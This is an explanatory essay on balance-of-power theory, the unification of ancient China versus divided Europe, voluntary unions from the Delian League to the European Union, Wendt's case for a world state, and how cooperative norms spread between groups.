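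Even so, the theory Kaufman and colleagues were testing was supposed to hold everywhere, so a handful of clear failures is enough to refute it. *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon 2009), a review of four books on the subject, argues that together they give strong reasons to reject the idea that a balance of power is the normal condition of international politics, though a weaker version of the theory might survive.

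In January 2026 Stephen Walt, another prominent advocate of the theory, invoked it in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* to explain how other countries were reacting to threats from Donald Trump. It is unclear how much such reactions prove, since countries can resent and obstruct a powerful state without being able to stop a conquest. Some scholars call milder forms of resistance to a leading power "soft balancing", but Kaufman and colleagues cite critics who see it as only ordinary diplomatic friction.

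Balancing can also go wrong when states counter their most urgent threat by bringing in a power they later cannot resist, as the Greeks did with Rome. Around 200 BCE, Rhodes and Pergamum faced a real threat from nearby Philip V of Macedon and appealed to Rome, which was farther away. Rome defeated Philip. By the 160s BCE at the latest, it dominated the whole Mediterranean, and it continued to do so for some six hundred years, according to the blogger ahorbinski's summary of the historian Arthur Eckstein's 2006 book on Rome's rise. Eckstein argues that Rome was no more warlike than its competitors.

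### Why Europe stayed divided

Between 1495 and 1815, the European great powers fought constantly and none of them conquered the rest. Balancing was part of the reason, but Hui thinks the would-be conquerors were also bad at conquest. France and the Habsburgs, the dynasty that ruled Spain and Austria, paid for their wars by methods that weakened them:

| What a state at war needed | How Qin got it | How France and the Habsburgs got it |
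|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Conscripted its own population | Hired mercenaries from military contractors |
| Money | Taxed households directly | Borrowed heavily and sold the right to collect taxes |
| Officials | Appointed them on merit | Sold offices to people with money |

These methods raised armies quickly. But mercenaries were expensive, and they mutinied when the money ran out, as it often did. Lenders did not trust kings to repay them, so they demanded control of future taxes. A ruler who had sold an office could not take it back without paying compensation, which made reform harder every year. France and the Habsburgs could beat their weaker neighbours but seldom managed to absorb them, and many wars ended with little changed.

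European rulers also treated each other less brutally than the Chinese states did. They used assassination and subversion, but they seldom broke diplomatic rules without offering an excuse, and they did not massacre whole defeated armies. Norms may explain part of this restraint. Hui suggests that European conquerors also had a practical reason for it, since they usually needed their current enemies as allies later.

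Ancient China and early modern Europe differed in many ways, and two cases are too few to show which differences mattered. Hui's better evidence comes from inside Europe. Prussia and Russia reformed their administrations, grew stronger, and joined Austria in dividing up Poland. Then the French Revolution ended the sale of offices and introduced direct rule, national taxation and mass conscription. Within two decades Napoleon dominated most of the continent. The mountains and the rival powers were much the same as before, so the reforms probably made a large difference.

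Napoleon still lost. France's reforms were so sudden that everyone could see the threat, whereas Qin had grown for decades while overshadowed by stronger states. Napoleon also relied on allies, who supplied half of the troops and other resources for the army of 600,000 he assembled to invade Russia in 1812. Qin had reportedly raised as many men against Chu from its own population alone, although France probably had more people (about 25 million) than all the Warring States together (about 20 million). When Napoleon's allies deserted, they took their armies with them. Prussia and Austria had survived their defeats and could rearm, and Britain had enough money and credit to pay others to fight.

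Many historians would start with geography. Jared Diamond popularised the *fractured-land hypothesis*, which holds that Europe's mountains and seas kept its peoples apart while China's geography let one state expand. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and co-authors tested the idea in 2023 with a simulation that uses spatial data on terrain and farmland. Chu, Peretto and Furukawa (2024) report in *Political Fragmentation versus a Unified Empire in a Malthusian Economy* that the results support the hypothesis.

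Chu and colleagues built a simpler model that shows why barriers could matter so much. States compete for land. More land per person means more food, and more food means more surviving children, who can take more land. The land that two states hold depends on their military power and population:

land of A ÷ land of B = (military power of A ÷ military power of B) × (population of A ÷ population of B)^φ

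The exponent φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily a larger population turns into more territory. High mountains would lower it. Suppose the two states are alike except that A has 20% more military power. Solving the model for the long run gives these results:

| φ | Population of A for each person in B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 6.2 |
| 1 | Grows without limit until B disappears |

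When φ is below 1, B loses land more slowly than it loses people, so those who remain have more land each and their numbers stabilise. This protection disappears when φ equals 1, and any lasting advantage, however small, then leads to a single empire. Better farming and rulers who take less for themselves are also advantages, because they leave more food for families.

Chu and colleagues apply their model to Qin, whose reforms weakened the aristocracy and whose irrigation works improved its farming, but Qin fits the model less well than this suggests. The two irrigation projects they mention date from 256 and 246 BCE, when Qin already held about half the territory, so they can only have helped with the final stage of its expansion. In the model, a state also has an advantage if its rulers take less in tax, while Qin took a great deal. Rulers in the model spend the tax on themselves, whereas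 Qin spent much of it on war, so the two don't quite contradict each other. But the model has no way to turn taxes into military power, which was central to what Qin did.

The model is also too slow to match Qin's conquest of China. If labour and land count equally in farming, a 20% military advantage with φ at 1 takes about 25 generations to produce a population ratio of ten to one. Qin went from reform to total conquest in 135 years. The model leaves out alliances, bribery and the sudden loss of whole armies, which explain much of what happened in China.

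Hui replies to the geographical argument that China had large barriers too, among them the Qin and Taihang mountains and the Yellow and Yangtze rivers. A simulation that measures terrain is a better test than a list of barriers, which does not show how much they hindered armies. Still, political outcomes have changed a lot while terrain has changed slowly. China was divided for centuries before Qin, and Rome once ruled much of Europe. Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography in their cases. For example, the Aegean helped keep the Persians out of Greece, while the Romans turned the entire Mediterranean into a supply route.

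Geography may explain more about what happened after the first empires fell. Chinese dynasties repeatedly collapsed and later rulers reunified the country, but nobody rebuilt Rome's empire in Europe. The threat of invasion from the steppe came mainly from one direction, and Chu and colleagues cite a 2018 model by Ko and co-authors in which China unified to meet it. That model is consistent with the simulations of cavalry and empire by Turchin and Bennett. Institutions also favoured reunification. The Qin dynasty had standardised the script, currency, laws and even the length of cart axles, so an ambitious general in a divided China inherited parts of a state that had already governed the whole country.

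New powers also kept entering the European system from its margins. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio, who argued that these powers, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly stopped whichever state was about to dominate it. This plausibly explains why Europe stayed divided, but it is worrying for anyone who hopes to repeat that outcome, because a system that already covers the whole planet has no outside powers that could intervene.

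Some scholars think Europe benefited from its division because competition between states encouraged economic development. Chu and colleagues include Walter Scheidel, a historian of Rome, in this group. He argues that division helped because no single ruler could block an innovation everywhere. If that is right, rivalry in Europe sped up the invention of dangerous technologies as well as useful ones.

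### Empires that come apart

Qin's empire lasted only fifteen years after it conquered its last rival. The First Emperor kept expanding on several frontiers, and his subjects had to support this through taxes, forced labour and military service. Many had so little to lose that rebellion seemed no more dangerous than obedience. After the emperor died, revolts spread across the country, and the dynasty fell in 206 BCE. Much of the administrative system Qin had introduced survived, and the Han dynasty used it to rebuild the empire.

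Chase-Dunn and Inoue (2024), in *Inequalities Within-Polities and in Interpolity Relations Since the Paleolithic Age*, argue that rise and fall is the normal pattern wherever societies have rulers. They find it among empires and among chiefdoms, such as those of the Savannah River valley in North America, where one chief would gain control of the neighbouring chiefdoms and the larger unit would later break up. In their account, a larger society needs more coordination, which gives elites a useful role, but the elites and their demands keep growing after that usefulness runs out. Eventually the economy cannot support them, and conflict breaks the society apart. Unity returns later because people still need coordination.

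The largest states have become much larger over the past five thousand years, but Chase-Dunn and Inoue describe this growth as irregular. Large powers mostly rose and fell within a familiar range, and occasional upsweeps carried one of them far beyond it. A projection that one state will eventually cover the world therefore rests on a few unusual episodes. Each had its own causes, such as the spread of cavalry, and more of the same causes would not necessarily produce another upsweep.

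The way powers come to lead has also changed. Ancient systems alternated between several competing states and one empire that covered all or nearly all of the core. Britain and the United States each became the leading power of its time without annexing the other great powers. Chase-Dunn and Inoue attribute this to capitalism, since a state that profits from trade and finance can draw wealth from distant places without paying to govern them. That explanation is probably incomplete, because Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany were modern powers that did try to conquer their main rivals, and coalitions defeated them.

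The number of independent states rose in the second half of the twentieth century as the European colonial empires dissolved. Kaufman and colleagues cite Robert Jackson's argument that a critical cause was governments' acceptance of the norm that nations had a right to rule themselves. Conquest has also become rarer since 1945. A forecast that extrapolated from the colonial expansion of the nineteenth century would have been badly wrong about the twentieth.

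None of this rules out a world state. Better transport and communications have repeatedly let rulers govern more territory from one place, and Kaufman and colleagues note that a new administrative technique can transform a system quickly. But the past record is a poor guide to whether such advances will let a state govern on a scale that none has reached before.

To end the competition, a world state would also have to last. If, for illustration, a divided world took 1,000 years on average to unite and a united one lasted 200 years on average, the world would be united one-sixth of the time. A world government that fell after two centuries might only postpone an evolutionary future. Its successor states would start competing again and would probably inherit its weapons.

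## How alliances turn into unions or empires

States that ally to hold off a conqueror may still lose their independence, either because the strongest member ends up ruling the rest or because the members agree to merge. A *voluntary union* is a merger in which independent states give up sovereignty to a common government without being conquered. It is the only route to a world government without conquest, so it matters what has led states to take it.

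### How Athens came to rule its allies

In 478 BCE, soon after the Greeks had repelled a Persian invasion, a group of mainly island and coastal cities formed what historians call the Delian League to carry the war to Persia. Thucydides writes in *History of the Peloponnesian War* that the allies hated their Spartan commander and wanted Athens to lead instead, though Herodotus gives Athens more of the initiative. Athens decided which cities would supply ships and which would pay money. The payments at first totaled 460 talents, or about 12 tonnes of silver. The League kept its treasury on the island of Delos, where the members met in council.

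Over time most cities chose to pay Athens instead of supplying ships, because their citizens did not want to serve far from home. This weakened the cities and strengthened Athens. Suppose a city that owed ten ships paid Athens to build and man them instead of supplying them itself. If the two later fell out, the city would lack those ten ships and their trained crews and Athens would have ten more, so the gap between them would be twenty ships wider. Thucydides blamed the allies for this and wrote that "a revolt always found them without resources or experience for war". A joint AI project that one member built and the others only funded would have the same weakness.

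The island of Naxos was the first member to leave, and Athens besieged it until it rejoined. Thasos rebelled in 465 over trading posts and a mine, and held out for about two years. Sparta secretly promised to help Thasos by invading Athenian territory, but an earthquake and a revolt at home prevented the invasion.

In 454 BC Athens moved the Delian League's treasury from Delos to its own acropolis. Fighting with Persia stopped around 450, which removed the League's original purpose (Lambert 2017, *Two Inscribed Documents of the Athenian Empire*), but Athens kept collecting money from the members. By 431 only Chios and Lesbos still supplied ships instead.

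An inscription from the Athenian acropolis shows what membership in the alliance had come to require, probably by 446, of Chalkis, a city that had joined a revolt. According to the translation in Attic Inscriptions Online's *Athenian relations with Chalkis*, every man of military age had to swear not to revolt, to denounce anyone who did, to pay tribute and to obey the Athenian people. Athens swore in return not to expel the Chalkidians or lay waste their city, as long as they obeyed. A few years earlier, the council of another city, Erythrai, had sworn loyalty to the Athenians and the allies, but the Chalkis oath named Athens alone. Lambert warns against treating such differences as evidence that Athens steadily hardened its terms, because it adjusted them to each case. The average burden of tribute was not much higher in 431 than when the alliance began, so Athens took away its allies'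 freedom to leave long before it took much more of their money.

In 451 Athens limited citizenship to people with two Athenian parents, so the allies had to obey an assembly in which they could not vote. The empire ended in 404, when Sparta defeated Athens. Morris (2005) thinks that Athens was in effect building a state, and that as late as 406 it was still most likely to become the capital of one. Nobody can test this claim, but Athens had survived revolts for seventy years, so its defeat does not prove that such an empire must fail.

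### Why the American states gave up power

Thirteen American states fought Britain together, and in 1781 their Articles of Confederation took effect, leaving most power with the states. Congress could declare war, make treaties and borrow money, but it could not tax anyone, regulate trade or force a state to do anything. Any amendment needed the agreement of all thirteen states.

Congress had to ask the states for money, and each state gained by letting the others pay. Congress twice proposed a duty on imports to raise its own income, but Rhode Island blocked the first in 1782 and New York the second in 1786. Britain kept forts on American soil, partly on the ground that the states were obstructing British creditors in breach of the peace treaty, and Congress could not make the states stop. Spain closed the lower Mississippi to American boats. When indebted farmers in Massachusetts rebelled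 in 1786, Congress failed to raise troops in time, and the state relied on a militia that merchants had paid for.

The Constitution drafted in Philadelphia in 1787 let a new government tax individuals and try them in its own courts, instead of sending requests to the states. Alexander Hamilton, one of its main advocates, argued that the old system's basic fault was making laws for states rather than people, because a law can be enforced against a state only by war. He also warned that states that stayed separate would fight one another and keep large armies, as European states did.

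It took concessions as well as fear to persuade the states. Small states got equal votes in the Senate. Slaveholding states could count three-fifths of their enslaved population towards their seats in the House of Representatives. Several doubtful states got a promise of amendments to protect individual rights. Even then, New York approved the Constitution by only 30 votes to 27.

The drafters also changed the rule for agreement, so that the Constitution would take effect among the states that accepted it once nine had done so. If each of the thirteen states had independently had a 90% chance of accepting, there would have been only about a 25% chance of all thirteen accepting, but more than a 99% chance of at least nine doing so. The states did not decide independently, though, because each acceptance made staying out less attractive. Rhode Island held out until 1790, when it accepted by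 34 votes to 32 after the Senate had voted to cut off trade with it.

When eleven states tried to leave the Union in 1860 and 1861, mainly to protect slavery, the federal government forced them back in a war that killed more than 600,000 people. Unlike the Naxians, who had no say in Athenian laws, these states had helped make the federal laws. But like Naxos, they had joined voluntarily and were not allowed to leave.

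### What brings states to the point of merging

William Riker argued in 1964 that a federation, a union whose members keep some powers of their own, begins as a bargain about military power. *Origin, Operation, and Significance* (Volden 2004) describes it as a bargain among politicians with expansionist and military concerns. Those who offer it want to enlarge their territory without conquest, usually to meet an outside threat or to prepare for aggression of their own. Those who accept give up some independence in return for protection or a share of the gains. This condition is loose, because most states face some threat or opportunity most of the time, and it doesn't explain why threatened states so often settle for an alliance.

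Joseph Parent's 2011 book *Uniting States* sets stricter conditions. According to Schwartz's *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union* (2019), Parent thinks that states unite only when they face an outside threat that is "optimally intense, indefinite, and symmetrically shared". A crisis must also make the danger obvious, and leaders must use the press, the army or political procedure to win over the people whose consent they need.

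"Optimally intense" means bad enough to justify union but not so bad that union would be useless. With invented numbers, suppose survival is worth 100 to a state and losing its independence costs it 20:

| Outside threat | Chance of surviving alone | Chance of surviving united | Gain from uniting, before the cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 95% | 99% | 4 |
| Serious | 50% | 85% | 35 |
| Overwhelming | 5% | 15% | 10 |

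Union is worthwhile for two states only when the threat is serious. The threat must also be roughly equal for both, because a state that faces a mild threat will refuse to unite with one that faces a serious threat.

In *Rethinking The Origins of Federalism*, Daniel Ziblatt (2011) asks what kind of union results when states unite, and how a founding state can be strong enough to bring the others in yet willing to leave them some power. He compares Germany with Italy, which both united in the nineteenth century. Most German states had working parliaments, tax systems and officials, so Prussia could bargain with their governments and let them keep governing. Several Italian states were so weak that they collapsed during unification. Piedmont, which led the unification, had no capable governments to share power with, so it extended its own administration over the whole country.

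### Seven cases compared

Germany fits Riker's argument well, though its union was far from purely voluntary. Prussia defeated Austria and its German allies in 1866, annexed Hanover and several other states, and brought the rest of the north into a federation. The southern states signed defensive alliances with Prussia that year. When France declared war in 1870, they fought on Prussia's side, and within about four months they had agreed to join. Prussia's chief minister, Bismarck, also secretly paid the king of Bavaria, who signed the letter offering Prussia's king the title of emperor. The money came from the confiscated fortune of the king of Hanover. Ziblatt's argument helps to explain the terms of the union. *Structuring the State by Daniel Ziblatt* (2019), the Frumious Consortium's blog review of his book, mentions an upper house that represented the states, and partly autonomous army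 units from Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg.

Parent is generous in counting Switzerland as a voluntary union, because it took a civil war to turn the centuries-old alliance of cantons into a federal state. In November 1847 the majority defeated a separate league of seven Catholic cantons in less than a month, with about a hundred deaths. The constitution of 1848 then bound every canton, including those that had voted against it. The foreign monarchies most likely to interfere were by then busy with revolutions at home, so the outside threat was lower than usual when the Swiss united.

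The Haudenosaunee confederacy is a harder case for Riker. It joined the Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca nations, in what is now New York State. Scholars date its founding anywhere from the twelfth century to around 1600. According to Haudenosaunee tradition, the danger that brought the five nations together was their own feuding, and a leader remembered as the Peacemaker persuaded them to stop killing one another. The clans' senior women choose some fifty chiefs, who meet in council and look for consensus. Riker could answer that the council had no power to compel the nations, so the confederacy was not a federation in his sense. Although the nations could not agree during the American Revolution and fought on both sides, the confederacy kept peace among them for a very long time.

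The European Union began in 1951, when six countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. They shared a serious threat, the Soviet Union, but American-led NATO provided most of their defence. In 1954 the French parliament rejected a treaty for a common European army. This suggests an answer to the question Riker left open: states that can get protection from an alliance have less reason to give up their independence for it. Members have since merged much of their law and trade, and most share a currency, but they keep control of their armies and most of their taxes. When Britain left in 2020, the other members did not use force to stop it.

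Schwartz describes how Egypt and Syria merged as the United Arab Republic in 1958, after both had rejected or postponed the idea for years. Syria had been through four military coups since 1949. In 1957 neighbours and Western governments wrongly concluded that Syria was about to become a Soviet satellite, and Turkey massed 50,000 troops on its border. Syria's Ba'ath party, which favoured Arab unity, held only 20 of 142 seats in parliament and feared that the communists would overtake it. With the party's encouragement, army officers left for Cairo to demand union, and told their own government only after deciding to go.

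Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had built his reputation on Arab unity and could hardly refuse a union with Syria. But Egypt needed the union less than Syria did, so Nasser could set the terms. Country Studies' *Egypt and the Arab World* reports that he insisted on a complete union instead of a federation, and on abolishing all Syrian parties, including the Ba'ath. Syrian politicians who disliked these terms were afraid to tell excited crowds that they opposed unity. Syria withdrew in September 1961, after a coup by officers who resented Egyptian control.

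Parent holds that a merger between a large state and a small one cannot be voluntary, and so leaves this union out. Schwartz objects that the weaker state asked for the union, and that fear of enemies at home and the ambitions of individual politicians mattered as well as foreign threats. Both objections seem historically right to me, but the case weakens Parent's argument less than it might.

Egypt and Syria were not equally threatened, and their union lasted three and a half years. The case also fits Ziblatt's argument, since Syria's government was too unstable for Nasser to trust it with power of its own.

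| Case | Outside threat | Coercion | Years taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delian League | Persia, until about 450 BCE | Sieges of members that left | 24, from founding to the move of the treasury | Athenian empire, until 404 BCE |
| United States | Britain and Spain | Little on entry; civil war over leaving | 7, from the Articles to the ninth acceptance | Federal state |
| Switzerland | Neighbouring monarchies, distracted by 1848 | Short civil war | 33, from the treaty of 1815 to the constitution | Federal state |
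| Germany | France | War and annexations in 1866 | 56, from the loose confederation of 1815 to the empire | Federal state under Prussian leadership |
| Haudenosaunee | None in the founding tradition | Mainly persuasion, according to tradition | Unknown | Lasting league without central force |
| European Union | Soviet Union, with NATO as the main defence | None | 75 so far | Shared law and market; members can leave |
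| United Arab Republic | Israel, Iraq and Western powers | Political pressure, no fighting | Less than two months | Break-up in 1961 |

Seven well-known cases cannot show how often threatened states unite, and many, like the six rivals of Qin, never do. But the cases suggest that a union is unlikely to be quick, voluntary and durable all at once. The American states came closest, and they already shared a language, had belonged to the same empire and had fought a war together.

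### Wendt's case for an inevitable world state

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, argues that the whole world will eventually unite. By a world state Wendt means a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Countries could keep their own cultures, economies and even armies, as long as a common authority could make binding decisions about force. The argument has five main premises:

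1. People want recognition as well as safety. To have recognition is to have rights that others must respect, as a citizen does and a slave does not.
2. Separate states cannot fully provide it, because each one reserves the right to decide for itself when to kill foreigners.
3. Unequal recognition does not last. People who lack it eventually resist, and suppressing them is expensive.
4. Rivalry makes war more destructive. States that fear one another look for better weapons and copy whoever finds them, so unresolved conflicts cost more and more.
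5. Every arrangement short of a world state leaves someone free to go back to violence, so none of them is stable.

Wendt describes the result as a series of stages:

| Stage | What states accept | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing; any state may destroy another | States conquer each other or wear each other out |
| Society of states | Each other's right to exist | Limited wars still kill people, and their cost rises |
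| World society | A duty to settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help the victim of a rogue state |
| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | Any member can leave and rearm |
| World state | A common authority that enforces everyone's rights | Wendt expects it to last |

The world can slip back to an earlier stage, but Wendt thinks it will move forward again because those stages are unstable too. If the Axis powers had conquered the world, for example, their subjects would either have broken away or won equal rights within a world state. Wendt considers a world state inevitable barring an outside shock such as an asteroid or a plague.

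Wendt guesses that a world state will emerge within a century, though the theory does not depend on that timing. As evidence of a trend, Wendt cites Robert Carneiro's estimate that there were 600,000 independent communities in 1000 BCE, against fewer than 200 states at the time of writing. At that average rate, the number halves about every 260 years, so going from 200 to one would take another two thousand years, and the number of states rose during the twentieth century. The trend therefore does not support the guess of a century, and a rivalry over a dangerous technology could end long before a world state emerged.

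The premises are also too uncertain to support the conclusion. Wendt concedes that very unequal societies have survived for long periods, and a prediction about what happens "in the long run" is compatible with almost any delay. Wendt calls the move from collective security to a world state the most difficult step in the argument, because collective security already seems to give people and states the recognition they want. The great powers may be the greatest hurdle, since they already enjoy the material benefits of recognition without having to answer to anyone. Wendt's solution is that destructive weapons will spread until smaller states and groups can threaten the great powers, which will then prefer a common law. But the great powers might instead try harder to keep others from getting such weapons. *Wendt's violation of the constructivist project* (2005) objects that Wendt belongs to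 a school which holds that people make and remake the rules of world politics, a view that makes a world state possible but not inevitable.

The main objection is that humanity as a whole has no outside rival, and if Riker and Parent are right, states merge because of an outside threat. Price's equation led to a similar difficulty, since competition between groups cannot favour cooperation when there is only one group. Wendt considers a version of the problem that concerns identity. A nation defines itself partly against foreigners, and a world state would have no foreigners to define itself against or to recognise it. Wendt answers that its own citizens and member countries would recognise it, and that it could define itself against the warlike past, much as Germany defines itself against the Nazi state. That may work for a few generations, until memories of war fade.

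A shared danger might push states to unite, as a common enemy does. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that the right size for a state depends on how destructive weapons are. Artillery helped kings defeat feudal lords and build larger states, and nuclear missiles now leave even the largest state unable to protect its people. Deudney concludes only that union has become more likely. Wendt agrees that danger alone is not enough, for two reasons he takes from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. Nuclear states can deter one another, so they may prefer a stand-off to surrendering their sovereignty. And even if everyone would be safer under a common power, no state can safely disarm first, because the power that would protect it does not exist yet. Wendt therefore relies on people coming to see themselves as part of a larger group.

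Deudney's idea has some historical support. The Haudenosaunee united to end their own feuds, Hamilton warned of war between the American states, and the memory of two world wars helped unite western Europe. But all three groups also had outside rivals, so none is a clean test. A country can also leave a shared danger to others more easily than it can an enemy, because it benefits from a union that prevents nuclear war even if it doesn't join.

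No two nuclear-armed states have merged since nuclear weapons were first built in 1945, and one such state, the Soviet Union, broke up into fifteen countries. Deterrence may have kept the danger below the level at which Parent would expect states to unite. A danger that deterrence could not contain would give states a stronger motive to unite, provided governments recognised it while they still had time to negotiate.

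## How fast cooperative norms spread, and what altruism adds

Rivals that refuse to merge can still come to share a *norm*, a rule of conduct that people or states expect one another to follow and disapprove of or punish one another for breaking. A norm that benefits the groups that follow it can spread in three ways. Groups that have it can replace groups that lack it, as cooperative institutions do in Turchin's simulation of war and empire. Groups can copy it from more successful neighbours. People can also leave badly run groups for better ones. Replacement usually takes centuries. Imitation and migration can be much faster, but they work only for some kinds of norm.

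### Replacement, imitation and migration

New Guinea is the usual place to measure replacement, because small groups there fought often and anthropologists recorded the results. *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995) compiles ethnographers' records of how often whole groups disappeared. According to its figures, as given in Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle*, between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups disappeared in each 25-year generation, depending on the people studied, with a median of 16.7%. Among the Mae Enga, whom Mervyn Meggitt had studied, 18% of clans disappeared per generation.

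From rates like these, Soltis and colleagues estimated that one trait that benefits its group would take roughly 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups. A simplified calculation shows where such a figure comes from. Suppose that groups with the trait never die out, that a fixed share *e* of the other groups dies out each generation, and that surviving groups of both kinds split at the same rate to fill the gaps. The ratio of groups with the trait to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e) per generation. To go from 10% of groups to 90%, this ratio must rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, so

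generations needed = ln 81 ÷ −ln(1 − e)

| Share of groups without the trait that die out per generation | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (lowest rate recorded) | 272 | 6,800 |
| 10% | 42 | 1,040 |
| 16.7% (median) | 24 | 600 |
| 31.3% (highest rate recorded) | 12 | 290 |

The calculation assumes that the trait completely protects a group from dying out. If the trait only halved that risk, the median case would take about 1,150 years instead of 600.

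Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002) explain in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* that when a defeated clan "died out", most of its members had usually survived and fled to other groups, which took them in. Replacement can still favour the winners' norms if refugees adopt the customs of their hosts. The New Guinea records show how fast replacement could work, but they contain little about which customs, if any, had helped the winners, so they don't show that replacement spread any particular norm.

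The Nuer of southern Sudan are a better-documented case. Their customs for paying bride-price in cattle held together larger tribes than the customs of the neighbouring Dinka did, so the Nuer could field larger forces. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries they expanded rapidly into Dinka land and absorbed many Dinka. Replacement can therefore be fast when one side has a large advantage.

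Turchin objects that the New Guinea rates describe clans, which are very small. Warring clans mostly belonged to the same people and spoke the same language. The island has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests that whole cultures rarely wiped each other out. A custom that varies from clan to clan might spread in 600 years, but one shared by an entire people would probably take far longer.

Cooperative norms can also spread by imitation, without anyone losing a war. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* describes a model, built by Richerson and Robert Boyd, in which people copy those who are doing well, including people in other groups. The stag hunt illustrates how this could work. Suppose everyone in one village hunts stag and everyone in the next hunts hare. Some of the hare hunters notice that their neighbours eat better and switch. They do badly at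 first because they have few partners. But if contact with the first village keeps enough of them hunting stag, the second village passes its tipping point and stag hunting sustains itself there. A third village can then copy the second.

In the model, norms can spread rapidly under conditions that Boyd and Richerson consider plausible, and good norms from different groups can combine. But people have to see that their neighbours are better off and guess correctly why. The norm must also hold once it is common, as stag hunting does. If people would still gain by breaking it, the group also has to copy the punishments that enforce it.

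Migration spreads cooperative norms best where people are free to leave and newcomers adopt local customs. If 2% of the people living under bad institutions left each year, half would be gone in 34 years. Governments can respond by improving their institutions or by stopping people from leaving. East Germany lost roughly a sixth of its population to the West between 1949 and 1961, and then built the Berlin Wall. Migration also does little for norms between states, because a state cannot move to a region with better norms.

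### Why tools are a poor guide to institutions

Charles Perreault's *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012) gives a much more optimistic picture of cultural change. It compared changes in human technologies in the archaeological record with changes in animals' bodies, and found that culture changed faster, even after allowing for differences in generation length.

Perreault also found that both kinds of change look faster when measured over shorter periods. If pots get 10% wider in one century and 10% narrower in the next, their measured rate of change is high over either century but close to zero over both. Recent changes are usually measured over short periods, so part of the apparent acceleration of culture comes from how it is measured. Perreault corrected for this in his comparison, and any comparison of a modern reform with an ancient one needs the same correction.

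The larger problem is that his data come from objects. One potter can copy a better pot, try it out, and go back to the old kind if it leaks. Nobody can try out a court alone, because a court works only if enough people obey its rulings. Outsiders seldom see all the rules that make it work, and people who do well under the old arrangements have reasons to resist new ones.

Some evidence suggests that social customs can change very slowly. Walker and colleagues (2012), who studied the Tupi-speaking peoples of South America, estimated that the customs they examined had usually changed fewer than five times in ten thousand years. Richerson and colleagues say that for most of history institutions changed too slowly for anyone living under them to notice, though people today can see them change. We therefore can't use Perreault's rates or the Tupi ones to estimate how long a new norm between modern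 governments would take to spread.

Spreading quickly also doesn't help if selection favours the wrong behaviour. In *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism*, Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth (2026) simulated people who live on a grid and harvest a renewable resource. Some never take more than the resource can replace, while others take as much as they can. They also differ in whom they attack, whom they let share their resource, and whether they watch how others harvest.

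In simulations where each place had its own resource, competition between groups favoured restraint enough to outweigh the advantage of greedy individuals, and rules for excluding and monitoring others spread along with restraint. When everyone drew on a single global resource, competition between individuals and between groups both favoured taking as much as possible, and the resource and the population collapsed every time. The Price equation would predict this, since a group that holds back leaves more for its rivals. The result suggests that faster copying would not produce global restraint, but it doesn't show that such restraint is impossible, because the simulated people inherit or copy their rules and cannot negotiate a treaty.

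### Generosity that depends on having enemies

People sometimes make sacrifices that bring them no advantage, and a theory of norms that ignored this would be too pessimistic. But the best-known account of how such altruism evolved gives little reason to hope for restraint between groups.

Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated small groups in which each person is either altruistic or selfish, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them. Altruists help their group at a loss to themselves. Tolerant people benefit from dealing with outsiders, while hostile people miss those benefits. Only people who are both altruistic and hostile, the *parochial altruists*, fight for their group. When two groups go to war, the one with more fighters is likely to win, and the winners' descendants replace some of the losers.

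Neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders could survive alone under the conditions Choi and Bowles thought likely for early humans. A tolerant altruist helps the group but doesn't defend it, and a hostile but selfish person gives up trade with outsiders without fighting them. The two traits can spread together because they help groups win wars. The simulated populations tended to settle into one of two states. In one, most people were parochial altruists and wars were common. In the other, most were tolerant and selfish, and groups traded in peace.

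How much war this requires depends on how much fighters give up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fighters leave 3% fewer children than others in their group, and that half of the groups have 60% fighters and half have 40%. The share of fighters then falls by about 0.7 percentage points per generation within each group. To keep the overall share steady, the groups with more fighters must grow by about 7% each generation while the others shrink by the same percentage.

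Researchers dispute whether early humans fought that often. Turchin and Gavrilets cite an estimate that war causes between 10% and 60% of male deaths in small-scale societies. But many of the societies behind such estimates farmed or kept livestock, and others had already met colonial powers, so they may not represent foragers of the last ice age well. In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands and Implications for the Origins of War* (2013), Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 societies of mobile foragers. More than half were committed by someone acting alone, and nearly two-thirds arose from accidents, family disputes, executions within the group or personal quarrels. Direct traces of war from before farming are scarce, but this is weak evidence of peace because so few skeletons of that age survive.

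Parochial altruism may explain how human generosity arose, but the evidence does not settle whether it does. In the model's peaceful state, groups leave each other alone because they benefit from trade, and hardly anyone is an altruist.

### What Britain gave up to end the slave trade

None of the three routes favours a norm that harms the group that follows it and benefits only outsiders. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape call Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive modern example of a country acting on such a norm. They count an action as moral if its supporters justify it on moral grounds and it leaves the country's own citizens worse off on balance.

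Parliament banned British participation in the slave trade in 1807, when Britain had more to lose than any other country. British ships had carried 52% of the enslaved people transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar. Both shares were rising. In 1833 Parliament voted to free more than 800,000 people enslaved in the empire, and paid their owners £20 million. Britain's campaign to stop other countries' slave traders lasted until 1867.

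Kaufmann and Pape estimate the cost as a share of British national income, averaged over the sixty years from 1808 to 1867:

| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| The slave trade itself, including goods sold to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices in Britain | 0.24% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
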